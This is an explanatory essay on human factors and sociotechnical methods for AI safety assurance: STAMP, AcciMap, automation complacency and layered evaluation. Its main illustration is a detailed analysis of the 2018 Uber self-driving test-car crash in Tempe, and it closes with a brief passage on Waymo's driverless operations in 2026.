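# Human factors and sociotechnical systems approaches to AI safety assurance

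## What human factors and sociotechnical analysis mean for AI safety

Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the discipline of studying how people interact with the other parts of a system and designing for safety, performance and well-being. Its practitioners study pilots, control-room operators and hospital staff at work, and redesign the equipment, tasks and organisation around them. *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a 2021 white paper from Britain's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), includes one of their working rules, which is to improve outcomes through the design of the system rather than by telling people to behave differently.

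A sociotechnical system is people, technology, organisation and rules considered together, because their interaction produces the outcome. Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, trace the term to British coal mining after the Second World War. A mine owner had brought in large machines that should have raised output per worker, but discontent and slowdowns were wiping out the gain. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute interviewed the miners and found that the old way of working had relied on small, stable teams paid by the weight of coal they cut. The new machines needed many workers at once and broke up those teams, so inspecting the machines alone could not have explained the lost output.

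Both traditions apply to AI because much of it affects the world through people's work. Organisations often introduce AI to take over tasks from people, but Vatn and Myklebust (2026) observe in *Human factors in the age of AI* that the operators frequently stay on and do different work.

If a hospital ward installs a model that monitors patients' vital signs and alerts the nurse when it predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, a data scientist can measure how often the predictions are right. But preventing deaths also depends on whether the nurse notices the alert among all the others, believes it, has time to check on the patient, and can get a doctor to prescribe antibiotics at night.

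### The vocabulary of safety assurance

Safety assurance means using evidence to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One way to present the evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in a defined context. A safety case for the sepsis alert would have to specify the ward, the staffing on each shift and the kind of patient, since evidence from an intensive care unit may not apply to a general ward where one nurse looks after eight patients.

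Someone has to decide what "acceptably" means. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University distinguished risk, which analysts define and measure, from safety, which is a social agreement about how much risk to accept. Testing the alert cannot determine how many missed cases a hospital should tolerate.

Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, which are outcomes that stakeholders will not accept, such as a patient's death from untreated sepsis. A hazard is a state of the system that, in bad enough conditions, leads to a loss. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, takes this definition from the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson and explains that it limits attention to states the system should never be in, which gives designers room to remove them. On the ward, the hazard is a patient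 who has sepsis while nobody is treating it. The hospital cannot control how virulent the infection is, but it has some control over how long the patient goes untreated. The definition of this hazard does not mention the model, and the hazard can arise from a missed prediction or from a correct alert on a screen that nobody is watching.

Model-centred evaluation means testing an AI model apart from the setting in which people use it, through benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) or accuracy studies. Such tests sometimes give inaccurate results even about the model itself. CIEHF cites an independent study of a widely used sepsis model. The study found that the model was significantly less accurate than its internal validation had suggested, and produced so many false alerts that it added to alert fatigue among staff. A better accuracy study might have caught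 much of this.

A Google Health system detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and in a retrospective study its accuracy was comparable to that of specialists. The researchers then observed it in use at clinics in Thailand. Lighting varied between clinics, and the system rejected many photographs as too poor to grade, although human readers could grade them. Staff retook the pictures several times, patients waited longer, and some received referrals they did not need. Backlogs built up when the internet connection slowed. The accuracy study did not measure these problems, so they do not contradict its findings.

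### How an accident can happen when every part works

Engineers long treated safety mainly as a matter of preventing parts from failing. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) argues that this is no longer enough. One example is an accident at a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water into a condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and left the controls alone. The signal happened to arrive when catalyst had already entered the reactor but the computer had only just begun to increase the cooling water, so the water stayed at a low rate. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted,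 and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

No component failed. Every part, including the software, did what its specification required, so a more reliable sensor or a backup computer would have made no difference. The design lacked a constraint on how the parts worked together, namely that cooling water must be flowing whenever catalyst starts to flow. To meet this constraint, the computer must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

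Leveson therefore distinguishes reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that a part will meet its specification over time and under given conditions, and an engineer can estimate it for a single valve. Safety depends on how the valve relates to the rest of the plant, so a valve that is safe in one plant may be dangerous in another. Dobbe applies this distinction to AI using Leveson's maxim, "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." Component failures still matter, and Leveson's theory includes them among the things a system must handle.

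The sepsis alert can fail in the same way as the reactor. A hospital might mute repeat alerts for half an hour to spare its staff, its pharmacy might release antibiotics only on a doctor's order, and its night doctor might cover three wards. Each arrangement is sensible and works as intended, but together they can leave a septic patient untreated for hours even when the model is right. There is some evidence that real hospitals have problems of this kind. MIT PSAS, the university's group for systems approaches to safety, has published a summary of a systems analysis of clinical decision support at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The analysis traced many failures to how the institution governed and maintained the technology, and not to the technology alone.

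### Rasmussen's levels, from the ward to the ministry

If interactions can cause accidents, an analyst has to decide how much of the system around a hazard to examine. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher at Risø National Laboratory, and his group began by designing control and safety systems for industrial plants. Accident records then led them to study operators, then the managers who set the operators' working conditions, and finally law and regulation. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, combined these in a diagram with six levels: the hazardous work itself, staff, management, the company, regulators and associations, and government. Laws, regulations, company policies and plans pass down through the levels, while logs, incident reports and safety reviews pass up.

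In the hospital, the nurse is at the staff level. A ward manager draws up the rota, the hospital's executives buy the alert and write the policy for using it, a regulator decides what evidence the vendor must produce, and a ministry sets the budget. Researchers had tended to study each level separately, in its own academic discipline. Rasmussen wanted studies that follow one hazard through the levels, partly because the levels change at different speeds. Technology changes fastest, followed by management structures and then legislation.

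Rasmussen also explained how a safe operation can become unsafe without anyone deciding that it should. People have some freedom in how they do a job, and they drift toward ways that take less effort, while managers press for lower cost. Both push work toward the boundary of safe practice. Where a system has several layers of defence, a breach of one has no visible effect, so nobody is warned. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for the vessel's design, the harbour, the cargo, passenger numbers and the timetable had each made savings in their own area, and none could see the state of the defences as a whole. He argued that if the final slip had not happened, a different one would probably have triggered the accident later. This claim is hard to test because accident reports seldom cover organisations that drifted and then recovered. Rasmussen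 and his colleague Svedung also used the levels in a diagram called an AcciMap, which links the causes of an accident from equipment and staff up to government.

Drift shows up first in the small departures from procedure that are part of any job. Specialists call the procedural version of a job work-as-imagined, and what people do in practice work-as-done. Rasmussen described the gap between the two in 1997, though he did not use these terms. Someone who writes an instruction usually has one task in mind, but the worker has several under way at once, so hardly anyone follows instructions to the letter. Even nuclear plant operators modify theirs, often for good reasons given their workload. Following rules exactly can stop work altogether, as when civil servants work to rule to bring an office to a halt.

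One consequence is that after an accident, investigators can nearly always find somebody who broke a rule. Rasmussen was therefore not surprised that accident reviews cite human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80% of cases. Another consequence is that the safety case for the sepsis alert rests on work-as-imagined if it assumes that the nurse opens every alert and records a response within five minutes, and nobody has observed a few night shifts to check.

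### STAMP: safety as a problem of control

Leveson built on the upper levels of Rasmussen's model. Her theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), describes every level from the legislature to the machinery in terms of control, and it covers a system's development as well as its operation. According to STAMP, accidents result from inadequate control, meaning that a safety constraint was missing or was not enforced.

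The basic tool is the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with the commands going down and the feedback coming up. A controller may be a person, a program or an organisation. To do its job it needs four things:

- a goal, such as keeping septic patients from going untreated
- some way to affect the process
- some way to observe the state of the process
- a model of the process, meaning a picture of its current state and of how that state can change.

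Many accidents begin in the last of these, when the picture does not match the process. Thomas (2024), who works on these methods with Leveson at MIT, teaches the idea with the example of a landing spacecraft. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, and a sensor registers the vibration as touchdown. The computer then records that the craft is on the ground, so it disables the thrusters while the craft is still in the air. The command was correct given that record. Leveson attributes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander to a misreading of this kind.

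People can have the same problem. According to Leveson, operators in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident sent a command to a valve and received confirmation that it had moved when it had not. The confirmation signal was wired to show only that power had reached the valve.

The nurse is also a controller, who gets feedback from the monitors, the patient's appearance and the alert. The nurse therefore needs a second mental picture, of the alert system itself. If the model skips patients with missing blood tests but the nurse assumes it covers everyone, the nurse will take the absence of an alert as a good sign. Leveson argues that a decision aid controls the process indirectly and is part of the loop, and that errors in it can lead to accidents. She therefore rejects the argument, which developers might make, that software is not safety-critical if it only advises and a person makes the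 decision.

There are also loops above the nurse, between makers and customers. Makers have to tell customers what working conditions the safety analysis assumed, and customers have to report back how the product performs. If the maker tested the sepsis alert on wards where nurses check vital signs every hour, a hospital where nurses check them every four hours needs to know that.

Leveson prefers constraints to chains of events partly because a chain leaves the investigator to choose how to explain the link between events, and that choice determines the remedy. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilot had asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo and then typed "R" into the flight computer, which turned the aircraft toward a different beacon near Bogotá. Both events are undisputed, but Leveson lists seven plausible explanations of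 how one led to the other, including a rushed crew, a chart that labelled Rozo with the letter R, gaps in the airline's training, and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases.

CAST applies the theory to past accidents, while STPA applies it before an accident happens. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives directions for beginners.

### What automation does to the people who supervise it

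STAMP leaves open how well a person can do the controller's job once a machine has taken over most of the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge took up that problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. Designers who regard operators as unreliable try to remove them, but Bainbridge noticed that the operators keep whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are usually watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

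Taking over is harder than it was before automation because operators lose manual skills they don't use. They also lose the knowledge needed to diagnose faults, which people acquire and keep by controlling the process and seeing the results. Yet operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than average. Bainbridge added that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training. Vatn and Myklebust see signs of the same loss with AI and cite a 2025 observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's term to human factors engineering itself and criticize its reliance on training,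 procedures, design and automation.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that nobody can monitor for rare faults by eye and that alarms must do it, which raises the problem of who notices when the alarm is broken. A busy ward is unlike those displays, so the half-hour figure does not apply to it directly.

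Her related point about trust transfers more easily. Operators stop checking automation that has worked acceptably for a long time, and the better it performs, the more complacent they become. At the National Academies workshop, David Bates of Harvard raised the same concern about medical AI, saying that people will oversee it less closely as it becomes more accurate. A fatal crash in Florida in 2016 shows how far attention can lapse. A Tesla on its "Autopilot" setting failed to brake for a truck crossing the highway, and the driver died. As Dobbe recounts, US investigators found that the vision system was neither designed nor able to detect crossing trucks, and that the car's design let drivers disengage for long periods, against the manufacturer's own guidance.

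Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. It appears in a single judgement, whereas complacency builds up over weeks of monitoring. A nurse who starts treatment because an alert fired, despite contrary evidence in the chart, makes an error of commission. It is an error of omission if the nurse walks past a grey and confused patient because no alert has fired. Accuracy tests of the model don't measure either error, because both occur after the model has produced its output. CIEHF suggests explanations and training as safeguards.

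Situation awareness is usually defined as having three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. A nurse might perceive that a patient's blood pressure has fallen, understand that the fall, together with a fever, suggests infection, and expect the patient to go into shock before morning. An alert that shows only "high risk" may prompt the nurse to act without helping at any of these levels, and the nurse then has little information to work from if the alert is wrong.

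This grasp takes time to build. Bainbridge reported that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a machine has no time to do this. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, which is why she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

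### Three layers of evaluation

The discussion so far implies that testing the model answers only part of the safety question. AI developers most often encounter this idea in the form presented by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023). *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* draws on Leveson's work and divides evaluation into three layers, each of which adds context.

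| Layer | What evaluators examine | For the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The AI system and its technical parts, usually in isolation | How often the prediction is right on recorded patients |
| Human interaction | People using the system, and the effects on them | Whether nurses who see the alert treat sepsis sooner, and whether they overlook patients it misses |
| Systemic impact | The wider systems around it, such as an institution, the economy or the environment | Whether the hospital cuts staff because it has the alert, and what happens to other patients |

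Their example is misinformation. A capability test can show that a model tends to produce false statements. Whether anyone believes them depends on who is using the model and how the application labels its output, so evaluators have to study users. Any damage to public trust in the media depends on social norms and institutions such as fact-checkers, so studying it requires research on a still larger scale.

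Weidinger and colleagues call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient". It can give early warning of harm, and developers can repeat it cheaply as they improve a model. Evaluators can work on all the layers at once instead of taking a product through them in order, and the boundaries between layers are gradual. The systemic layer is the hardest to evaluate, because institutions and economies are noisy and some effects appear only after wide deployment. The framework has stayed in use, for example in *Position*, where Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) sort the history of evaluation in language technology by the same layers.

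The DeepMind group also collected every safety evaluation of generative AI known to them up to October 2023. Most were at the capability layer, and few studied human interaction or systemic impact. The group did not consider the collection complete, and it is now three years old. Standards have been slow to cover human factors. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but in May 2026 Vatn and Myklebust found no human-factors standard written for the development and assessment of modern AI. In their reading, even the next edition of IEC 61508, a main international standard for functional safety, will refer more clearly to AI and cybersecurity but leave human factors largely implicit.

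## The 2018 Uber test-car crash in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had added sensors and driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat to supervise the software and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had recorded its sensor readings, the software's decisions and video of the operator, so investigators could reconstruct the crash to a fraction of a second.

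### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The road was dry, the street lights were on, and the speed limit was 45 mph. Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away.

The software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would probably continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to "other" objects, so it treated them as standing still. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its earlier positions and started again.

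| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and moving along the left lane |
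| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software registers an emergency |

The system tracked Herzberg until the crash as she crossed the road. Her successive positions would have shown that she was crossing, but the software kept discarding them. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. In Leveson's control theory terms, the software had a faulty process model because its representation of the road did not match actual conditions.

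The software then had 1.2 seconds left, but its designers had limited how it could brake. They defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed (jerk). In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second. Uber called this delay "action suppression" and used it to reduce the risk that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the software did not warn the operator that the delay had begun. After the delay, it would brake up to its limits only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even if braking harder would have made the collision less severe.

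The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and Vasquez turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

Even without the pause, the software's limits on braking would have let the car slow by only about ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or 8 mph, in the 1.2 seconds available. At the maximum permitted jerk of 5 m/s³, the brakes would have taken 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum permitted deceleration of 7 m/s². Uber later removed the pause, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and let the software brake hard to soften a collision.

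The Volvo also had its own factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on, in 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system was designed to protect pedestrians. But Thatcham Research in Britain also re-enacted the crash on a closed course, using a dummy with a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its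 radars' frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking should take priority, and the two systems then ran together.

### The operator, the company and the state

Uber expected its unfinished software to make mistakes and relied on the operator to catch them. Its procedures told operators to hold their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake. Video from inside the car shows that Vasquez spent 34% of the driving time on public roads looking down toward the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap before the crash on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators logged events. The tablet's data show no interaction at that time, and the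 streaming provider's records show a television programme playing on her account for the whole trip.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, 243 feet away, just as Herzberg was entering the next lane. A driver who braked as hard as possible within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. That is enough time for a driver watching the road, but it leaves little margin for a slow reaction at night.

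Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Bainbridge's argument about monitoring predicts that attention tends to lapse in such a job, and the investigators called the prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

Uber had made the operator's job harder a few months earlier. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. The company then introduced the tablet, which made recording simpler, and gave both tasks to a single operator so that it could run more test cars. This removed the person who might have spotted the hazard or noticed that a colleague was watching television. The remaining operator also sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

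Supervisors could have replaced some of that oversight by watching video from inside the cars, but they rarely did. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Its checks usually followed a report about a particular person, so the figure is a poor guide to how common phone use was. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

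The division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and no formal safety plan. The head of operations was also the safety manager but had no experience in safety management. The company enforced its drug-testing policy so loosely that Vasquez had never taken a test, and nobody asked for one after the crash.

Arizona did not ask Uber for a safety plan. An executive order issued 17 days before the crash required a written statement only from companies that tested cars with nobody inside. Uber always had an operator aboard, so it submitted nothing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. By the time of the final report, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. Uber's engineers and Arizona's rules therefore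 both relied on the assumption that the operator would be paying attention.

### The probable cause and the criminal case

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her personal phone. It listed three contributing factors at Uber, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against complacency. It also cited insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department and the conduct of Herzberg, who was crossing outside a crosswalk with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.

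The National Transportation Safety Board made six recommendations, which differ in emphasis from its finding of probable cause. They were addressed to the federal regulator, the state of Arizona, the association of state motor vehicle administrators and Uber. The board called for safety plans, including measures against operator inattention, to be evaluated before testing began, and for Uber to finish building a safety management system.

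The agency does not determine legal liability. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation.

### Eight methods applied to one crash

While the investigation was still under way, human-factors researchers used the crash to compare ways of analysing accidents. About 1,700 people die on British roads each year, but Britain had no national body for investigating road collisions, as it has for air, sea and rail. The RAC Foundation, a transport research charity, was leading a government-funded trial of better collision investigation and needed a method of analysis. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight candidate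 methods to the Tempe crash. A guide of the same title (Stanton, 2019) sets out all eight analyses.

Some of the methods focus on causes close to the crash. A fault tree, for example, starts with the collision and works backward through the conditions that had to occur together. The Uber tree has three: Herzberg crossed at an unsuitable place, the emergency braking did not activate, and the operator intervened too late. The tree shows that removing any one of these could have prevented the crash, and Volvo's simulation supports this for the braking. It traces the causes back as far as Uber's engineers and work schedules, but does not include the regulators.

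The researchers scored the methods on four sets of criteria:

- systemic: how many of Rasmussen's six levels, from equipment to government, the method covers
- theoretical: how many of seven principles of accident causation, also drawn from Rasmussen, it can represent
- methodological: among other things, the evidence that it is reliable and valid
- practical: how easy, quick and useful it is.

AcciMap, the diagram that Rasmussen and Svedung developed to link causes across levels, came out best overall.

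### Building the Actor Map and the AcciMap

The analyst begins with an Actor Map, which lists everyone and everything that could have influenced the crash and places each at a level of the system. Stanton and colleagues used Rasmussen's six levels, added two above them for national committees and international influences, and identified 19 actors. The International Organization for Standardization is at the top, followed by the Society of Automotive Engineers, the federal government, and the governments and regulators of California and Arizona. Uber, Volvo, the city's planners and Uber's engineers come next. The operator and Herzberg are near the bottom, just above the car, the bicycle, the road and its signs. Physical things count as actors because their design influenced what people did. For example, the central reservation had a brick-paved path that looked like a place to cross, although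 signs prohibited crossing there.

The analyst then asks what each actor did, or failed to do, that contributed to the crash. Each answer goes into a box at that actor's level, and arrows connect the boxes that influenced one another. The Uber AcciMap has 39 boxes. Finally, the analyst proposes changes at each level. This produced 21 recommendations, which range from new standards for road tests to putting phones in the glovebox before the car moves.

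One path runs from government to the road as follows:

1. California's regulators revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company disputed that it needed permits. Arizona's governor then encouraged it to test there.
2. Uber moved its programme to Arizona and designed the work as eight-hour shifts with one operator per car.
3. The operator watched a television programme and only glanced at the road from time to time.
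4. The operator saw Herzberg too late, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

An arrow in an AcciMap shows that one factor influenced another, but not how strongly, so each link needs checking against the evidence. The link between the lone operator and the unnoticed phone is strong, since a colleague in the next seat would probably have seen the screen. The link between the governor's invitation and the lone operator is weaker. A regulator could have questioned the staffing, as Pennsylvania did after the crash when it began asking for either a second operator or enhanced training in tests above 25 mph. But California's permit conditions, as the NTSB describes them, called for trained operators who actively monitored the car and did not mention a second person, so Uber might have cut its crews to one operator even if it had stayed in California.

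The AcciMap also shows how much an analysis depends on the preceding investigation. Stanton and colleagues had only a short preliminary report and news coverage. They describe the road as unlit, whereas investigators later found the street lighting sufficient to see Herzberg. They also attribute the disabling of the Volvo's braking to Uber's wish to avoid an erratic ride rather than to radar interference. Their diagram has no box for the unwatched video or the missing safety department, because these came out later. They acknowledge that road-collision data mostly concern the driver, the vehicle and the road, and that investigators would have to collect much more from the higher levels.

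### What HFACS and CAST show instead

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which came from aviation, gives analysts a ready-made list of failures at four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, supervision and organisational influences. For the Tempe crash, Stanton classified the operator's use of the phone as a routine violation and the failure to keep track of the road as a perceptual error. Stanton listed the disabled Volvo system, the misleading path and the operator's competing tasks under preconditions, "overtasking of driver" under supervision, and Uber's failure to identify risky behaviour in its test programme under organisational influences.

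Because every analyst uses the same categories, an agency can count how often, for instance, poor supervision appears across hundreds of crashes. But the table does not show how one entry led to another. The original four levels also stop at the organisation, so the Uber analysis leaves out Arizona's state government, although some later versions of HFACS include government.

CAST, the accident-analysis method based on Leveson's STAMP theory, starts with the control structure. At each level, the analyst asks which constraint was missing or unenforced and what feedback the controller lacked. In Stanton's analysis, Volvo allowed Uber to disable its safety system, government had no regulations for testing automated vehicles, Uber's training and procedures did not keep operators off their phones, and the car did not warn the operator about a pedestrian. The analyst also asks why each decision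 made sense to the person who made it, by examining what that person believed about the system.

Stanton concluded that the failures mainly concerned control rather than feedback. The final investigation makes this hard to defend. Uber's managers had cameras pointed at their operators but seldom looked at the footage, so they barely used a feedback channel they already had. A CAST analyst who had the final report would probably have treated this as one of the main failures.

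### Why the researchers chose AcciMap, and what AcciNet adds

The ratings of the three methods show what the researchers were weighing:

| Criterion | AcciMap | HFACS | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels covered, out of six | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Principles of causation covered, out of seven | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Evidence of reliability | Medium | Medium | No rating |
| Built-in list of causes | No | Yes | Yes |
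| Ease of use | High | High | Low |
| Time needed | Low | Medium | High |

AcciMap covers as much of the system as CAST in much less time, which matters to a body that might investigate many crashes. It has no built-in list, which makes it flexible but leaves more to the analyst's judgement, so the researchers wanted a classification scheme added before anyone used it nationally. A later section looks at whether analysts agree.

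The result deserves some caution because the people who applied the methods also rated them, and judged AcciMap partly by principles from the 1997 Rasmussen paper that introduced it. Stanton and colleagues admit that its good score on those principles is no surprise. However, Stanton had helped develop one of the competing methods and did not recommend it. In *Complexity theory in accident causation*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues later used AcciMap to look for such principles in 11 catastrophes, which led them to question AcciMap's capabilities.

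The one principle that AcciMap could not represent is gradual drift from safe to unsafe operation, a serious gap in this case. Uber weakened its safeguards in stages. It switched off the Volvo braking, built in the one-second pause, and then took out the second operator. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that Uber had dropped the observer because tests were going so well, and he also called this complacency. An AcciMap can include a box for each change, but it does not show their order or how each one made the others more dangerous.

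It also concentrates on what went wrong. *The Accident Network (AcciNet)*, by Salmon, Hulme and colleagues, introduces a method that includes normal performance and demonstrates it on the same crash. AcciNet maps how failures, normal performance, and human and non-human actors are related. The Tempe record includes plenty of normal performance. The sensors reported no faults, the software held back the brakes as designed, and Uber's new tablet did make logging easier. A search for failures might miss these, although each helps to explain the crash. Leveson's chemical reactor example is similar, because every part of the reactor worked to specification. AcciNet's developers had not yet formally tested its reliability and validity when they introduced it.

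### What testing the perception software would have found

A good test of the perception software could have exposed a large part of the problem. If the test cases had included someone pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from a crosswalk, engineers would have seen the software change its classification and reset the predicted path each time. They could then have fixed the fault, as Uber did after the crash. When Uber simulated the same scene with its September 2018 software, the new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This was the company's own simulation, but it suggests that better perception alone would have saved Herzberg.

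It is hard to know which cases to include. Uber trained operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers on the road. The software's designers nevertheless left jaywalkers out of the design. An analyst who compared the training course with the design would have found the mismatch before any test revealed it.

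Other parts of the problem lay outside perception. The one-second pause was in the motion-planning software, so engineers would have had to test the whole driving system to see its effect. Finding the conflict with Volvo's braking required examining the complete vehicle. No software test would have revealed that the operator was watching television, that nobody was reviewing the video, or that Arizona had not asked about either. These facts determined how much a perception error would matter. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash and logged the same error on the tablet.

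Uber's accident record gave little warning of the crash. Since September 2016, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the test car. The fleet had also driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times.

### Individual responsibility and hindsight

Stanton and Salmon (2020), in *Actor Map and AcciMap*, write that their approach moves attention from the driver and the pedestrian to the wider influences that were necessary for the collision. One objection is that a systems account excuses individuals. Vasquez knew that Uber banned phones, and the programme was already playing when the car reached the public road, so boredom during that trip cannot be the whole explanation. A driver who watched the road would probably have prevented the death, but Vasquez's choice to look away can seem minor in a diagram of 39 unweighted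 boxes.

The criticism of the missing weights is fair, but a court has to decide whether a person is culpable, while an accident analyst has to find out what would prevent the next crash. Uber had already dismissed nine operators for using phones, and this had not stopped phone use in its cars. After the crash, it adopted measures that work on any operator. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

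A systems account can, without reducing anyone's responsibility, extend it to people whom an account of the last six seconds leaves out, such as the managers who removed the second operator and left the video unwatched. The criminal case ended with the conviction of the most junior person involved.

Hindsight is a harder problem because it affects both kinds of account. Anyone who knows about the crash can easily pick out the decisions that led to it and forget how many similar decisions did no harm. It can also bias measurements. In a police test four days after the crash, an officer driving at 5 mph could see a stand-in pedestrian when the car was 637 feet from the crash site, but the officer knew that someone would be there.

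One safeguard against hindsight bias is to ask what people could have known at the time. By early 2018 Uber knew that operators used their phones, that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks, and that it had halved its crews, so criticism of its risk assessment does not depend on hindsight. On that evidence, Landsberg's description of the crash as "predictable and avoidable" is reasonable if it refers to the kind of crash and not to this particular one. Criticism of the governor's invitation relies more on hindsight, because several states were competing for test programmes and the invitation looks like a step toward a death mainly to someone who already knows about it.

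### Driverless cars in 2026

The Tempe crash depended on a lapse by the person supervising the car. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi service, no longer has a supervisor in the car. In 2019 it held California's only permit for testing without a driver and had not yet used it. By November 2026 its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. The company's own analysis of its driverless miles up to June 2026 found substantially fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers.

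In November, California barred the cars from its freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year.

The injury comparison measures how often people get hurt, averaged over all the roads and conditions in which the cars drive. It is the right way to judge whether the cars are safer than human drivers overall, and it is far better evidence than Uber ever had. The freeway incidents concern how the cars interact with road crews and police officers, which makes up a tiny share of the miles. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so the incidents do not add to its count of injury crashes, and a regulator who looked only at that count would not know about them.

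## An autonomous infusion pump in intensive care

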